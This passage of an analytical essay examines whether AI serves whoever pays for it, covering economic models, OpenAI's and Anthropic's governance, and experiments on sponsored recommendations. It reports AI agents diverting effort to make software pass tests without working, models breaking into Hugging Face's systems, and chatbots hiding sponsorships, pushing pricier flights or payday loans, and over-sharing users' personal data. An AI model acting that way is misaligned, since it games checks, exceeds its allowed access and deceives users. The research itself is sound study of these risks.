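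Competition may protect a user even from a developer whose interests differ from hers. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a doctor who consults several AI models, each sponsored by a drug company. Each model favours good treatment but also its sponsor's drug. Suppose there are three companies, and each model's score is h, the benefit to the patient, plus 3 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. Whichever of the three drugs the doctor prescribes, the average score is h + 1. The extra 1 is the same for every drug, so the average ranks the drugs by their benefit to the patient, as an honest adviser would.

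Collina and colleagues prove that when some weighted average of the providers' goals is close to the user's goals, competition can leave the user about as well off as a perfectly aligned model would. In the version most like a subscription, the user tries every model and signs up for the best one. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the result to many users with different goals, if companies can tailor their models to each user.

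Joan can rely on this only if she can judge how well each model serves her, which is hard for anyone who needs advice. The providers' biases also have to cancel out. If all three models favoured expensive treatments, every average of them would too. And the theorem protects whoever the user is. If the user is the retailer instead of the doctor, competition among software firms gives the retailer a scheduler that serves it better, so in the workplace the market objection supports the payer claim.

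Advertisers fund the free chatbot, so it might steer Joan towards a lender or recruitment site that has paid to be recommended. It cannot steer her too far, because advertisers will not pay to reach people who have stopped using the chatbot. The payer claim therefore predicts that the chatbot will favour advertisers in close decisions more than it will give plainly bad advice, and researchers can test this experimentally.

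The employer's chatbot is the simplest case, because the retailer both pays for it and writes its standing instructions. Joan and the retailer both want quick answers about stock and returns, but they disagree about her hours. The retailer could tell the chatbot to refer all questions about hours to the personnel department, and Joan can't switch to another provider.

A benefits agency's chatbot might tell Joan whether she can claim anything for her lost earnings. She helps to fund it through her taxes, but officials decide what it is for. They may prefer a chatbot that answers only the question asked if ministers judge the agency on how little it spends, but will want one that gives people relevant information without being asked if ministers want everyone entitled to money to receive it. In the Stone Center interview, Kasy gives the harsher example of the American immigration agency ICE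 using software from the company Palantir to target raids. Palantir may sell the software for profit, but that does not explain the agency's choice of target.

Payment seems to secure loyalty only when the payer can notice disloyalty and take the money elsewhere. Joan can do that to some extent as a subscriber, but hardly at all as a taxpayer.

### When AI fails the firm that owns it

Kasy's conclusion assumes that AI does what its controllers want. Pinter, who works at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves central banks, models what happens when it does not. Each firm in the model hands its AI capacity to an AI agent. The agent divides the capacity between useful work, a, and an unauthorised task, b, such as getting software to pass its tests without making it work. The owner knows that the agent may do this but cannot dictate the split. The agent maximises

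mΠ(a) + f(b),

where Π is the firm's profit, m is the share of profit that people expect to keep after a possible disaster, and f is the agent's score on the unauthorised task. The score rises with b, but ever more slowly.

Market prices can restrain the agent only because it gives some weight to profit. If agents everywhere divert more capacity, workers have less useful AI beside them and produce less. Firms then want fewer workers, and wages fall until everyone has a job again. Total profits fall too, but cheap labour and scarce AI make one more unit of useful AI work more profitable. Diverting that unit now costs the firm more, which gives the agent a reason to return to useful work. If the agent gives its score little enough weight, it may divert nothing.

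The risk of disaster weakens the restraint. In the model, the more capacity all agents divert, the more likely a disaster is to destroy part of everyone's output. A disaster reduces profits but not the agents' scores, so as the danger grows, useful work becomes less attractive to them and they divert still more. With one set of illustrative numbers, the economy can settle with agents diverting either about 3 or about 87 per cent of capacity, depending on how much diversion they expect.

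No single owner has much reason to prevent this. If a thousand equal firms share any damage equally, and one firm's AI adds $1 million to the expected damage, its owner bears $1,000 and the other firms bear the rest. Investors consider the danger to their own income, but each treats its probability as fixed. In Pinter's one-industry example, they install about 16 per cent more AI than would be best for people overall. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that companies count the immediate benefits of deploying AI and leave society with the risk of misalignment.

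Pinter also shows that less AI is not always better. With two industries, more AI in one can make the other's product scarcer and more valuable, which draws agents in the second industry back to useful work. A tax on AI capacity can therefore help in one industry and harm in the other.

To gauge the scale, Pinter prompted four language models three times each for plausible values. The central answers imply that agents divert between 1 and 7 per cent of capacity and that the chance of disaster is between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. These figures deserve little weight because they are language models' guesses about AI systems.

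The economic model partly supports the claim that AI serves those who pay for it. In the model, firms have some protection against AI that wastes their own resources, but much less reason to prevent harm to others. But the model cannot show AI favouring owners over workers, because the same households own the firms and do the work. In a real economy, owners and workers are often different people, and the restraint on the AI works partly by lowering wages.

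### Capitalism or growth as the cause

In *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (Jacobin, 2026), the sociologist Nick Couldry goes further than Kasy. He starts from a September 2026 blog post in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the company could rely less and less on a model's written reasoning to check what the model was doing. Pachocki still proposed pacing the development of self-improving AI rather than halting it, and Couldry says Pachocki's reason was competition. Couldry calls capitalism the disease behind such reasoning. He thinks a profound conflict with human life is inevitable when companies develop very powerful computing almost entirely for economic ends.

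Kasy treats stories of runaway machines as a distraction from conflicts between people. Couldry connects runaway machines to these conflicts, arguing that the pursuit of profit leads companies to build systems they cannot check. The AI owners Pinter describes behave similarly, since each ignores what their own AI adds to a shared danger.

Couldry's word "inevitable" is only justified if companies put profit first every time it matters, yet he himself reports that OpenAI withheld its GPT-6.1 Astra model three weeks after Pachocki's post. He may be right to doubt that such restraint would survive greater commercial pressure, but that is a prediction. His argument also requires AI to be safer under some other system, although governments competing for military advantage could cut the same corners without any shareholders. *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*,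 by the technologists Schneier and Sanders (2026), treats the two kinds of problem as distinct. A model that conceals its reasoning would be a technological problem for a ministry or a cooperative as much as for OpenAI, whereas carrying on despite the concealment, for fear of losing to a rival company, is a problem of capitalism.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) blame the pursuit of economic growth. They belong to the post-growth school, which wants rich countries to stop treating GDP growth as a goal. They argue that people cannot expect to align AI with human well-being and a sustainable environment while the economy is not aligned with these goals.

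This adds harms that people can miss when they ask Kasy's question of who picks the objective. If AI makes a factory more efficient, for instance, the factory may produce more and use more energy in total. Owners, workers and customers could all be happy with that even though it harms the climate. O'Neill and colleagues also object to maximising any single objective, whoever picks it. They prefer "satisficing", which means meeting several minimum standards at once without pushing any one goal to an extreme. A satisficing scheduler might give everyone at least twenty hours a week, keep queues under five minutes and earn the shop a reasonable profit.

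Their diagnosis depends on the claims that growth cannot be separated far enough from the use of energy and materials, and that extra income does little for people whose needs are already met. Many economists dispute both. The diagnosis also depends on AI adopting the goal of the economy around it. O'Neill and colleagues write that developers in a growth-seeking economy would be training AI to pursue exponential growth. This is the weakest step, because developers train language models to predict text, please raters and solve problems with checkable answers, not to increase GDP. The desire for growth surely affects which systems companies build and how fast, but that does not mean the systems themselves will pursue growth.

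Satisficing would not remove the conflict in the shop either. Somebody would have to decide on the twenty hours, and Joan and the retailer would probably choose different numbers.

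## Investors, company missions and who has the final say

Kasy assumes that the companies that control AI mostly seek profit. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted unusual legal structures that are supposed to hold them to a public mission as well. If these structures work, they could affect people who never deal with either company, because the developer trains the model and sets rules that operators can't override. The retailer would still be free to choose what its scheduler optimizes for.

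### What the law asks of each kind of company

Directors of an ordinary American company work under shareholder primacy, the principle that they run the company for the people who own its shares. In everyday business they still have wide discretion, because they can defend most generous decisions as good for long-run profits. The principle constrains them more when somebody offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). He says Elon Musk's offer was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to police a public forum.

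The board of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that worry against the price. In 2010, Maryland passed the first law allowing such companies, according to Project Liberty's *The new trend in tech* (2025). According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

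In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance. In a listed company, they need at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. If a scheduler built on Anthropic's model cuts Joan's hours, she may well count as someone affected by the company's conduct, but she cannot sue Anthropic's board for ignoring her. Even a shareholder would find the case hard to prove. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* criticises AI companies for promising sweeping, undefined benefits without specific goals or dates.

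Anthropic also has a purpose trust. An ordinary trust holds property for particular people, who can sue a trustee who neglects them. A purpose trust serves a goal instead, so its terms or a court must name someone else to enforce it.

| Legal form | What those in charge must pursue | Who can take them to court | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | The shareholders' interests | Shareholders | Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind |
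| Public benefit corporation | A balance between shareholders, people affected and a stated public benefit | Shareholders with a large enough holding | Anthropic; OpenAI's commercial company |
| Purpose trust | The goal written into the trust | Whoever the trust's terms or a court names | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Charitable nonprofit | Its charitable mission | Mainly the state attorney general | The OpenAI Foundation |

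### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it added a "capped-profit" company, which limited how much investors could earn. The Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) notes that the size of the cap is not transparent. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning this company into a public benefit corporation and releasing it from the nonprofit's control. In exchange, the nonprofit would have received shares and used them to fund separate charitable projects. OpenAI's leaders said they needed the change to secure more investment.

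In an open letter in April 2025, opponents asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could enforce the charity's mission, to block the plan (Weiss, 2026). At least three Nobel laureates signed the letter. After a review lasting more than a year, Delaware agreed in October 2025 not to object to a revised version of the plan (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

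Under that version the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. It owns 26 per cent of the shares, while Microsoft owns 27 per cent, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The campaign behind the open letter counts 20 concessions in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). It thinks the most important is that the company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders in safety and security decisions. The campaign still thinks the outcome contradicts OpenAI's charitable mission.

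The need for capital pushed OpenAI to loosen its structure, and outsiders with legal power partly reversed the change. It is unclear whether the Foundation will use the powers it kept. Nine of its eleven directors also sit on the commercial company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the settlement. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, the researcher who proposed the narrow definition of alignment. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

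In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal right to fire him but could not make the decision last. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and four days later Altman was coming back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. A later independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about safety, so the dispute was not simply between mission and profit.

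A Harvard Law Review chapter, *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, suggests why special corporate forms may not protect a private AI company's mission. They guard against shareholders' usual powers, such as lawsuits and votes on directors, but the greater threat may come from other groups around the company. OpenAI's staff, for example, brought Altman back without needing a vote.

Decisions to release a model normally start with management. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company began rewriting in August 2026, an internal group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and the safety committee oversees the result. The committee can make the final decision, but only if it is willing to overrule Altman.

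### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reports that the company sold them at $83 each, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Buyers received a claim on Anthropic's profits but very little say in how it earns them.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects, and can remove, four of Anthropic's seven directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four current trustees, including Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. A fifth trustee seat is empty.

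Anthropic's seven co-founders control most other decisions. A company they own holds a special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on nearly everything else, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. The share pays no dividend and lapses once that company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote it, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. Public shareholders divide the other 49.9 per cent with the founders, who also own ordinary shares. Anthropic warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Amazon and Google, two of its business partners, hold shares that normally carry no vote.

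This makes it harder to say that Anthropic "serves investors". The claim is wrong if it means that investors control the company's decisions. It could also mean that the company makes money for them, and the founders share that interest because each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, which they can do without losing the special share. Their votes would therefore protect them from a shareholder revolt if they turned down a profitable product, but also if they released a dangerous one.

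The trust is a weaker check on the founders than its four seats suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Mowshowitz also thinks the trustees look more like experts in good governance than in AI safety. Before the listing, investors had a separate way to override the trust's directors, according to a paper summarised by Governance Intelligence. The paper argued that this protected investors' money but might weaken the directors' pursuit of safety. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the trust was "a gamble of sorts" on its trustees' character. Frazier had seen no explicit rule requiring management to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

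Even shareholders without votes have some influence over a company that needs their money, and so do customers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from an amended filing that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of sales. Price cuts and discounts had reduced revenue by around $600 million since the previous quarter, and quarterly growth had slowed from about 144 to 47 per cent.

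Anthropic's spending commitments put more financial pressure on it than its operating loss of $567 million that quarter. Its costs included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a scheme that matches employees' charitable donations, and without them it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. But even though the founders cannot be outvoted, they still have to find customers for the computing power the company has committed to pay for.

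In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the company less because of its public mission, but the shares sold above the expected range of $70 to $78. The price alone does not show whether investors expect the mission to cost them nothing, or expect it to cost something and think the growth is worth it.

### What a comparison of three companies can show

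On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, published a study of whether a company's legal structure affects its conduct. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. All three say their work should benefit humanity, but the study finds that all three end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". Lévesque's explanation is that AI systems are so expensive to train and run that companies have to keep raising money, which leaves them little reason to put the mission first when doing so would hurt the business.

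Two policy changes fit this account. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders?* points out that OpenAI dropped safety from its mission statement, along with a commitment to being "unconstrained" by the need to make money for investors. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. OpenAI's change is weak evidence, because a mission statement shows little about what a company does, and OpenAI's legal duty to put safety decisions ahead of shareholders stayed in place. Anthropic's change is stronger evidence, because the old promise could have stopped a valuable product.

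Lévesque's announcement of the study, *Coming Soon* (2026), gives its conclusion in a modest and a strong form. The modest form is that corporate structure alone does not force AI companies to live up to their missions, and one company that had the structure and neglected its mission would be enough to establish that. The strong form is that such structures "cannot withstand financial pressure", and three companies are too few to support it. All three spend vast sums on computing and compete for many of the same customers, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of legal form from that of the industry. Alphabet is also an awkward case for the explanation, because it can fund much of its AI work from its other businesses. If it behaves like the other two, the need to raise money cannot be the whole cause.

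Public conduct is also a biased sample, because outsiders hear about harmful releases but rarely about profitable products that a board turned down. A better test would follow companies that changed their legal form while their business stayed much the same. Veeva Systems, a software company, listed its shares in 2013 and became a public benefit corporation in 2021, so researchers could compare its conduct before and after the change. However, Veeva is far smaller than Anthropic and may never have faced such expensive choices.

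Lévesque proposes that campaigners use shareholder activism and the duties that securities law places on listed companies. Securities law looks more promising at Anthropic, because a listed company that advertises its caution and secretly abandons it risks a lawsuit for misleading investors. Activists who rely on votes will fail unless the founders fall out, since only then do the public's votes decide how the special share counts. Both methods are also available mainly to shareholders, so they would help Joan only if a shareholder took up her cause.

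### Restraint that costs money

A single decision that put the public ahead of profit would contradict the claim that these companies resolve *any* tension in favour of financial interest. OpenAI made several decisions in 2026 that may qualify. In early August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was delaying its Astra model because of what it could do in cyberattacks. OpenAI has since released the model. Later that month, it disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI has since reported that it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra,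 which is the decision that is hard to reconcile with Couldry's argument.

These decisions were expected to squeeze profit margins because monitoring would need 20 per cent more computing during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment research when it began moving paused work to more secure systems after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic, its main rival, kept going and said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

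But a costly pause can be good business. If a pause costs a company $100 million, and carrying on would expose it to an expected $150 million in lawsuits and lost customers, it should pause even if its managers care about nobody else. If the company's own exposure were only $20 million, while people who could never trace the damage back to it stood to lose $500 million, it would pause only if it gave weight to those people. Outsiders see the same pause in both cases, but not the estimates behind it.

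OpenAI's August pause looks more like the first case. The victim was a known company and the break-in was public, so even a purely selfish developer would have had good reason to stop and fix the problem. The delay to Astra is slightly better evidence of concern for others, because much of the damage from cyberattacks would fall on strangers, though an attack traced to Astra would have been a disaster for OpenAI too.

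A company's restraint would mean more if the harm were slow or hard to trace, or if the company held back for months while a rival took its customers. It would also mean more if a safety committee stopped a release that the chief executive wanted and the decision held. The events of 2023 are a reason to wait and see whether such a decision holds.

Anthropic said it withdrew its promise to pause because a developer that stops alone may leave the lead to less careful ones. Mowshowitz reads its share filing as taking the same position, that Anthropic will slow down if the whole industry does. This could be a sincere judgement about safety, since pausing alone would hurt the company badly and may do little for everybody else. But a company that only wanted to keep its market share would take the same position. Anthropic's support for binding rules on every developer, including itself, would be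 better evidence of sincerity, though some critics call even that regulatory capture.

All these decisions concern security and catastrophic harm. The duty that the attorneys general obtained from OpenAI's directors also covers safety and security decisions. It would not apply to a scheduler that follows its instructions, doesn't break into any computer systems and leaves Joan with eight hours of work a week. OpenAI would earn money from every rota the scheduler drew up.

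## Experiments on AI systems caught between a seller and a user

A travel site's booking assistant and a shop's staff assistant may run on the same model. They behave differently because each company writes its own system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Users normally cannot see this prompt. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a company can use it to give the model secret instructions that conflict with the user's.

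Developers publish rules for conflicts between an operator, such as a seller, and a user. OpenAI ranks the operator's instructions above the user's, and both below hard rules that neither can override. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to treat an operator rather like a reasonable employer, whose instructions a new employee would usually follow without demanding a reason. In principle, a user cannot cancel the operator's instructions by typing new ones.

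Under Anthropic's constitution, an operator can limit what Claude does for users but cannot turn it against them. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and it should not manipulate them against their own interests or help anyone break consumer-protection law.

OpenAI's rules allow ordinary salesmanship. *AI Agents and the Law* discusses an example from those rules in which the assistant represents a seller and declines to give information about a competitor's product. Few shoppers would expect a seller's assistant to do otherwise. The paper contrasts this with an agent that a platform offers as a shopping helper, but whose system prompt makes it hide cheaper sellers. That agent would be working partly for the platform without the shopper knowing.

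The issue became more pressing in early 2026, when OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that within six weeks the advertisements were earning money at a rate of about $100 million a year. Google had already put advertising into its AI-written search summaries. OpenAI said at launch that it would label the advertisements, show them separately from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. Researchers have mostly tested a more aggressive arrangement, in which the operator asks the model itself to sell.

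### A flight at twice the price

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up 23 models as booking assistants for a travel site. In the system prompt, they told each model that the site had deals with certain airlines and encouraged it to favour those airlines' flights, without ordering it to. A customer then asked for a recommendation, and the model had two flights to choose from, with the sponsored one costing nearly twice as much. They picked the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial so that a model's preference for a particular brand would not distort the results.

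Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83 per cent of trials, Qwen3 Next in 70 per cent, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28 per cent. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

The models treated richer customers worse. They recommended the sponsored flight 64 per cent of the time to customers whose messages suggested a well-paid job, and 49 per cent of the time to the others. In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues gave the models exact figures for the customer's wealth and the site's commission, and fitted this equation to their choices:

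P = σ(α + β(cₙ − cₛ)/w + γrcₛ)

P is the probability that the model recommends the sponsored flight. The prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights are cₛ and cₙ, w is the customer's wealth, r is the commission rate, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. α is the model's general leaning towards the sponsor, while β and γ measure how much weight it gives to the customer's loss and the site's gain. If the sponsored ticket costs $600 more, the difference is 1 per cent of the wealth of a customer with $60,000, but 10 per cent for one with $6,000. A model with a positive β will therefore recommend the ticket less often to the poorer customer.

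Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but less consistently to the commission. Maier and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 per cent changed its rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, whereas raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points.

A salesperson on commission would push harder when the commission rose, whereas these models mostly followed an instruction to favour the sponsor and applied it less to customers who could not afford the sponsored option. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a chatbot maximises its owner's profit. The models may not have held back out of kindness, since Wu and colleagues note that they often reasoned that a customer who cannot afford a ticket is unlikely to buy it. Models recommended the expensive flight 21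 per cent of the time when customers could afford only the cheaper one, and 32 per cent of the time when customers could afford neither, although buying it would have put those customers further into debt.

In another experiment, the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. Every model brought up the sponsored alternative in at least some trials, GPT-5.1 in 88 per cent and Grok 4.1 Fast in all of them. The researchers detected no false statements about the flights, but when the models raised the sponsored flight, they hid its price 21 per cent of the time and the sponsorship 65 per cent of the time, on average. Claude Opus 4.5 never hid the price and almost never made the sponsored flight sound better than the requested one, but it failed to disclose the sponsorship in 98 per cent of cases.

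The concealment figures are rough because another AI model judged whether each reply disclosed the sponsorship. Maier and colleagues gave three AI judges the same 1,000 replies, from a different set of models. The share rated as hiding the sponsorship ranged from 5 to 34 per cent, depending on the judge. Even the share rated as recommending the sponsored flight ranged from 47 to 71 per cent.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether models would promote something harmful. A customer in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt included an instruction to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, when necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models suggested the lenders at least 60 per cent of the time. The tenth, Claude Opus 4.5, did so in no more than 1 per cent of trials.

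According to the payer claim, a chatbot funded by advertising would favour advertisers mainly in close decisions, because users who get bad advice will leave. Most of these models favoured advertisers even when the decision was not close. But no customer in the experiment could leave, so it shows what the models will do when asked to favour advertisers. A company that was losing customers might stop asking them to do so.

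A model's behaviour in one of these tests poorly predicts its behaviour in another. GPT-5.1 often promoted the payday lenders, but it never promoted a sponsored study service when students brought it maths problems it could solve itself. Claude Opus 4.5, which avoided the lenders, mentioned the study service in a quarter of its replies.

### What a user can do about it

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models from the original study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time, and the OpenAI models 53.0 per cent. The researchers then added to the customer's message a request of at most thirty tokens (words or parts of words) for the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. The rates fell to 1.0 per cent for the open-weight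 models and zero for the OpenAI models.

Other requests worked less well. Telling the open-weight models to ignore any instruction to favour sponsors cut the rate to 3.7 per cent, and asking them to act as an independent travel adviser cut it only to 20.1 per cent.

The operator's instructions are supposed to come first, but the user could override them here because the operator had only suggested a preference and the user's request for a table left little room to act on it. An operator could forbid comparison tables, but the study did not test that. The request also told the model to choose the cheapest flight, in a task designed so that the cheapest flight was the right answer. Joan would find it harder to protect herself this way when she asks what to do about her lost hours, because she may not know what a good answer would include.

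The open-weight models mentioned payday lending in 958 of 1,000 replies to customers in financial distress, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier and colleagues argue that asking for a table would not help these customers, who are in no position to shop around, but they tested such requests only on the flight task. They counted promotions by searching for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", which would also count warnings against such loans. They estimate that this inflated the count by less than 2 per cent, but they checked only 30 replies by hand, too few to support such a low figure.

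### Telling the model whom it works for

An operator can also tell a model outright whose interests to serve. Wu and colleagues told models to serve only the customer, only the company or both equally. Most shifted in the expected direction, but many stopped well short of putting the customer first. In Maier and colleagues' version, GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45 per cent of the time with no such instruction. The rate was 26 per cent when it was told to serve the customer, 47 per cent when told to serve the site and 35 per cent when told to weigh both equally.

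Wadi and Ma studied the same question in *Whom Do AI Agents Work For? Role Assignment Induces Sponsorship Bias in LLM Recommenders* (September 2026). They varied which party a shopping agent was assigned to, according to Li's *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026). As their title indicates, they concluded that the assigned role can itself bias a model towards sponsors.

In Wu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 per cent of the time, even when told to serve only the customer. Claude Opus 4.5, with extended reasoning off, recommended it much less than before, whichever party the prompt named.

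Since all the models received the same instructions, differences this large must come from how their developers built them. Developers can decide how far a model will go for an operator, but some of what these experiments measured is probably a side effect of training for other things. OpenAI, for example, is very unlikely to have wanted a model that promotes sponsors more when told to serve the customer. Larger models treated customers better in the Claude and Gemini families and slightly better in the GPT family, but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

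The system prompt told the models to promote payday lenders only when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude may have refused because it followed that condition more closely than the other models did, rather than because it went against what the paying operator wanted. A firm order to promote the lenders to every user would better test whether a developer's rules can hold against a paying operator.

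Sellers had little influence in a test where the agent worked for the user and they could influence it only from outside. In *SovereignPA-Bench*, Liu (2026) had 17 open-weight models book things for a user through a simulated platform. Moving a more expensive option to the top of the list and labelling it "Sponsored" and "Best match for you" changed the agents' choices only slightly. Sponsors had far more influence in Wu and colleagues' experiment, where the operator's own instructions favoured them. The two tests also used different models and tasks, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

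Agents that were supposed to serve the user still gave the platform personal details it did not need. When the booking form included two "recommended" fields that were unnecessary for the service, the share of bookings in which the agent sent such details rose from 2.4 to 58 per cent. No one had told these agents to favour the platform, but they filled in forms too readily.

### Human shoppers and a persuasive chatbot

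The customers in all these experiments were simulated, but Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran two experiments with 2,012 real people who often read e-books. Each person used either a search page or a chatbot to choose a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

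| How the sponsored books were promoted | People who chose one | Average score for spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| By a persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

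The score in the last column is the number of sponsored books a person named as promoted, divided by the total number of books they named. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

Replacing the search page with a chatbot did not by itself significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but telling the chatbot to persuade nearly tripled it. With labels and an advance warning, the share was 5.7 percentage points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. When the chatbot persuaded openly but without labels, only 22 per cent of people reported noticing any bias. Telling it to hide its intentions made it less persuasive but made its bias even harder to detect.

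Afterwards, people could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this to mean that the persuaded shoppers were as convinced by their choices as everyone else. But the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average no worse than the others. The experiment shows that a chatbot can change what people choose, but not how much they lose when the sponsored product is worse or costs twice as much.

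When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, most people who had kept their book still kept it. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by 1.2 points in the search group. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the sponsorship labels all along.

Salvi and colleagues used five leading models and found no significant differences between them in any of the groups. Wu and colleagues, whose prompt only encouraged models to favour sponsors, found large differences. Perhaps models differ mainly when the operator leaves them some discretion rather than telling them plainly to sell. But Salvi and colleagues had only about 80 participants for each combination of model and promotion method, so they could easily have missed moderate differences.

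Li found that a chatbot can also steer people through the questions it asks. One model asked a simulated shopper a single question about two products, and a second model, which did not know which product was sponsored, made the recommendation. Telling the first model that the platform would benefit from one product, but that it should remain helpful, changed none of the 40 choices. Telling it to ask about the sponsored product's strengths and not its rival's raised the share of sponsored choices from 40 to 70 per cent. The shopper's answer and the second model's recommendation could both be honest, because the bias came from what the first model did not ask. The test was small and artificial, but it used a newer model, GPT-6 Sol.

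### From customers to workers

An employee who asks their employer's chatbot about unpaid overtime has fewer alternatives than a shopper and more to lose. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected agents that deal with several parties whose interests conflict. It mentions an HR agent mediating between two employees.

In a direct test, an employer would instruct a model to discourage claims about hours or pay, and an employee would then ask it what they are entitled to. No published test of this kind has turned up. The closest is *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026), which studied job applicants. It asked 18 models to prepare for interviews by choosing 25 questions from a bank of 200. Fifty of the questions, such as "Are you pregnant?", were unlawful under American federal law. Nine lawyers checked the classification and mostly agreed with it.

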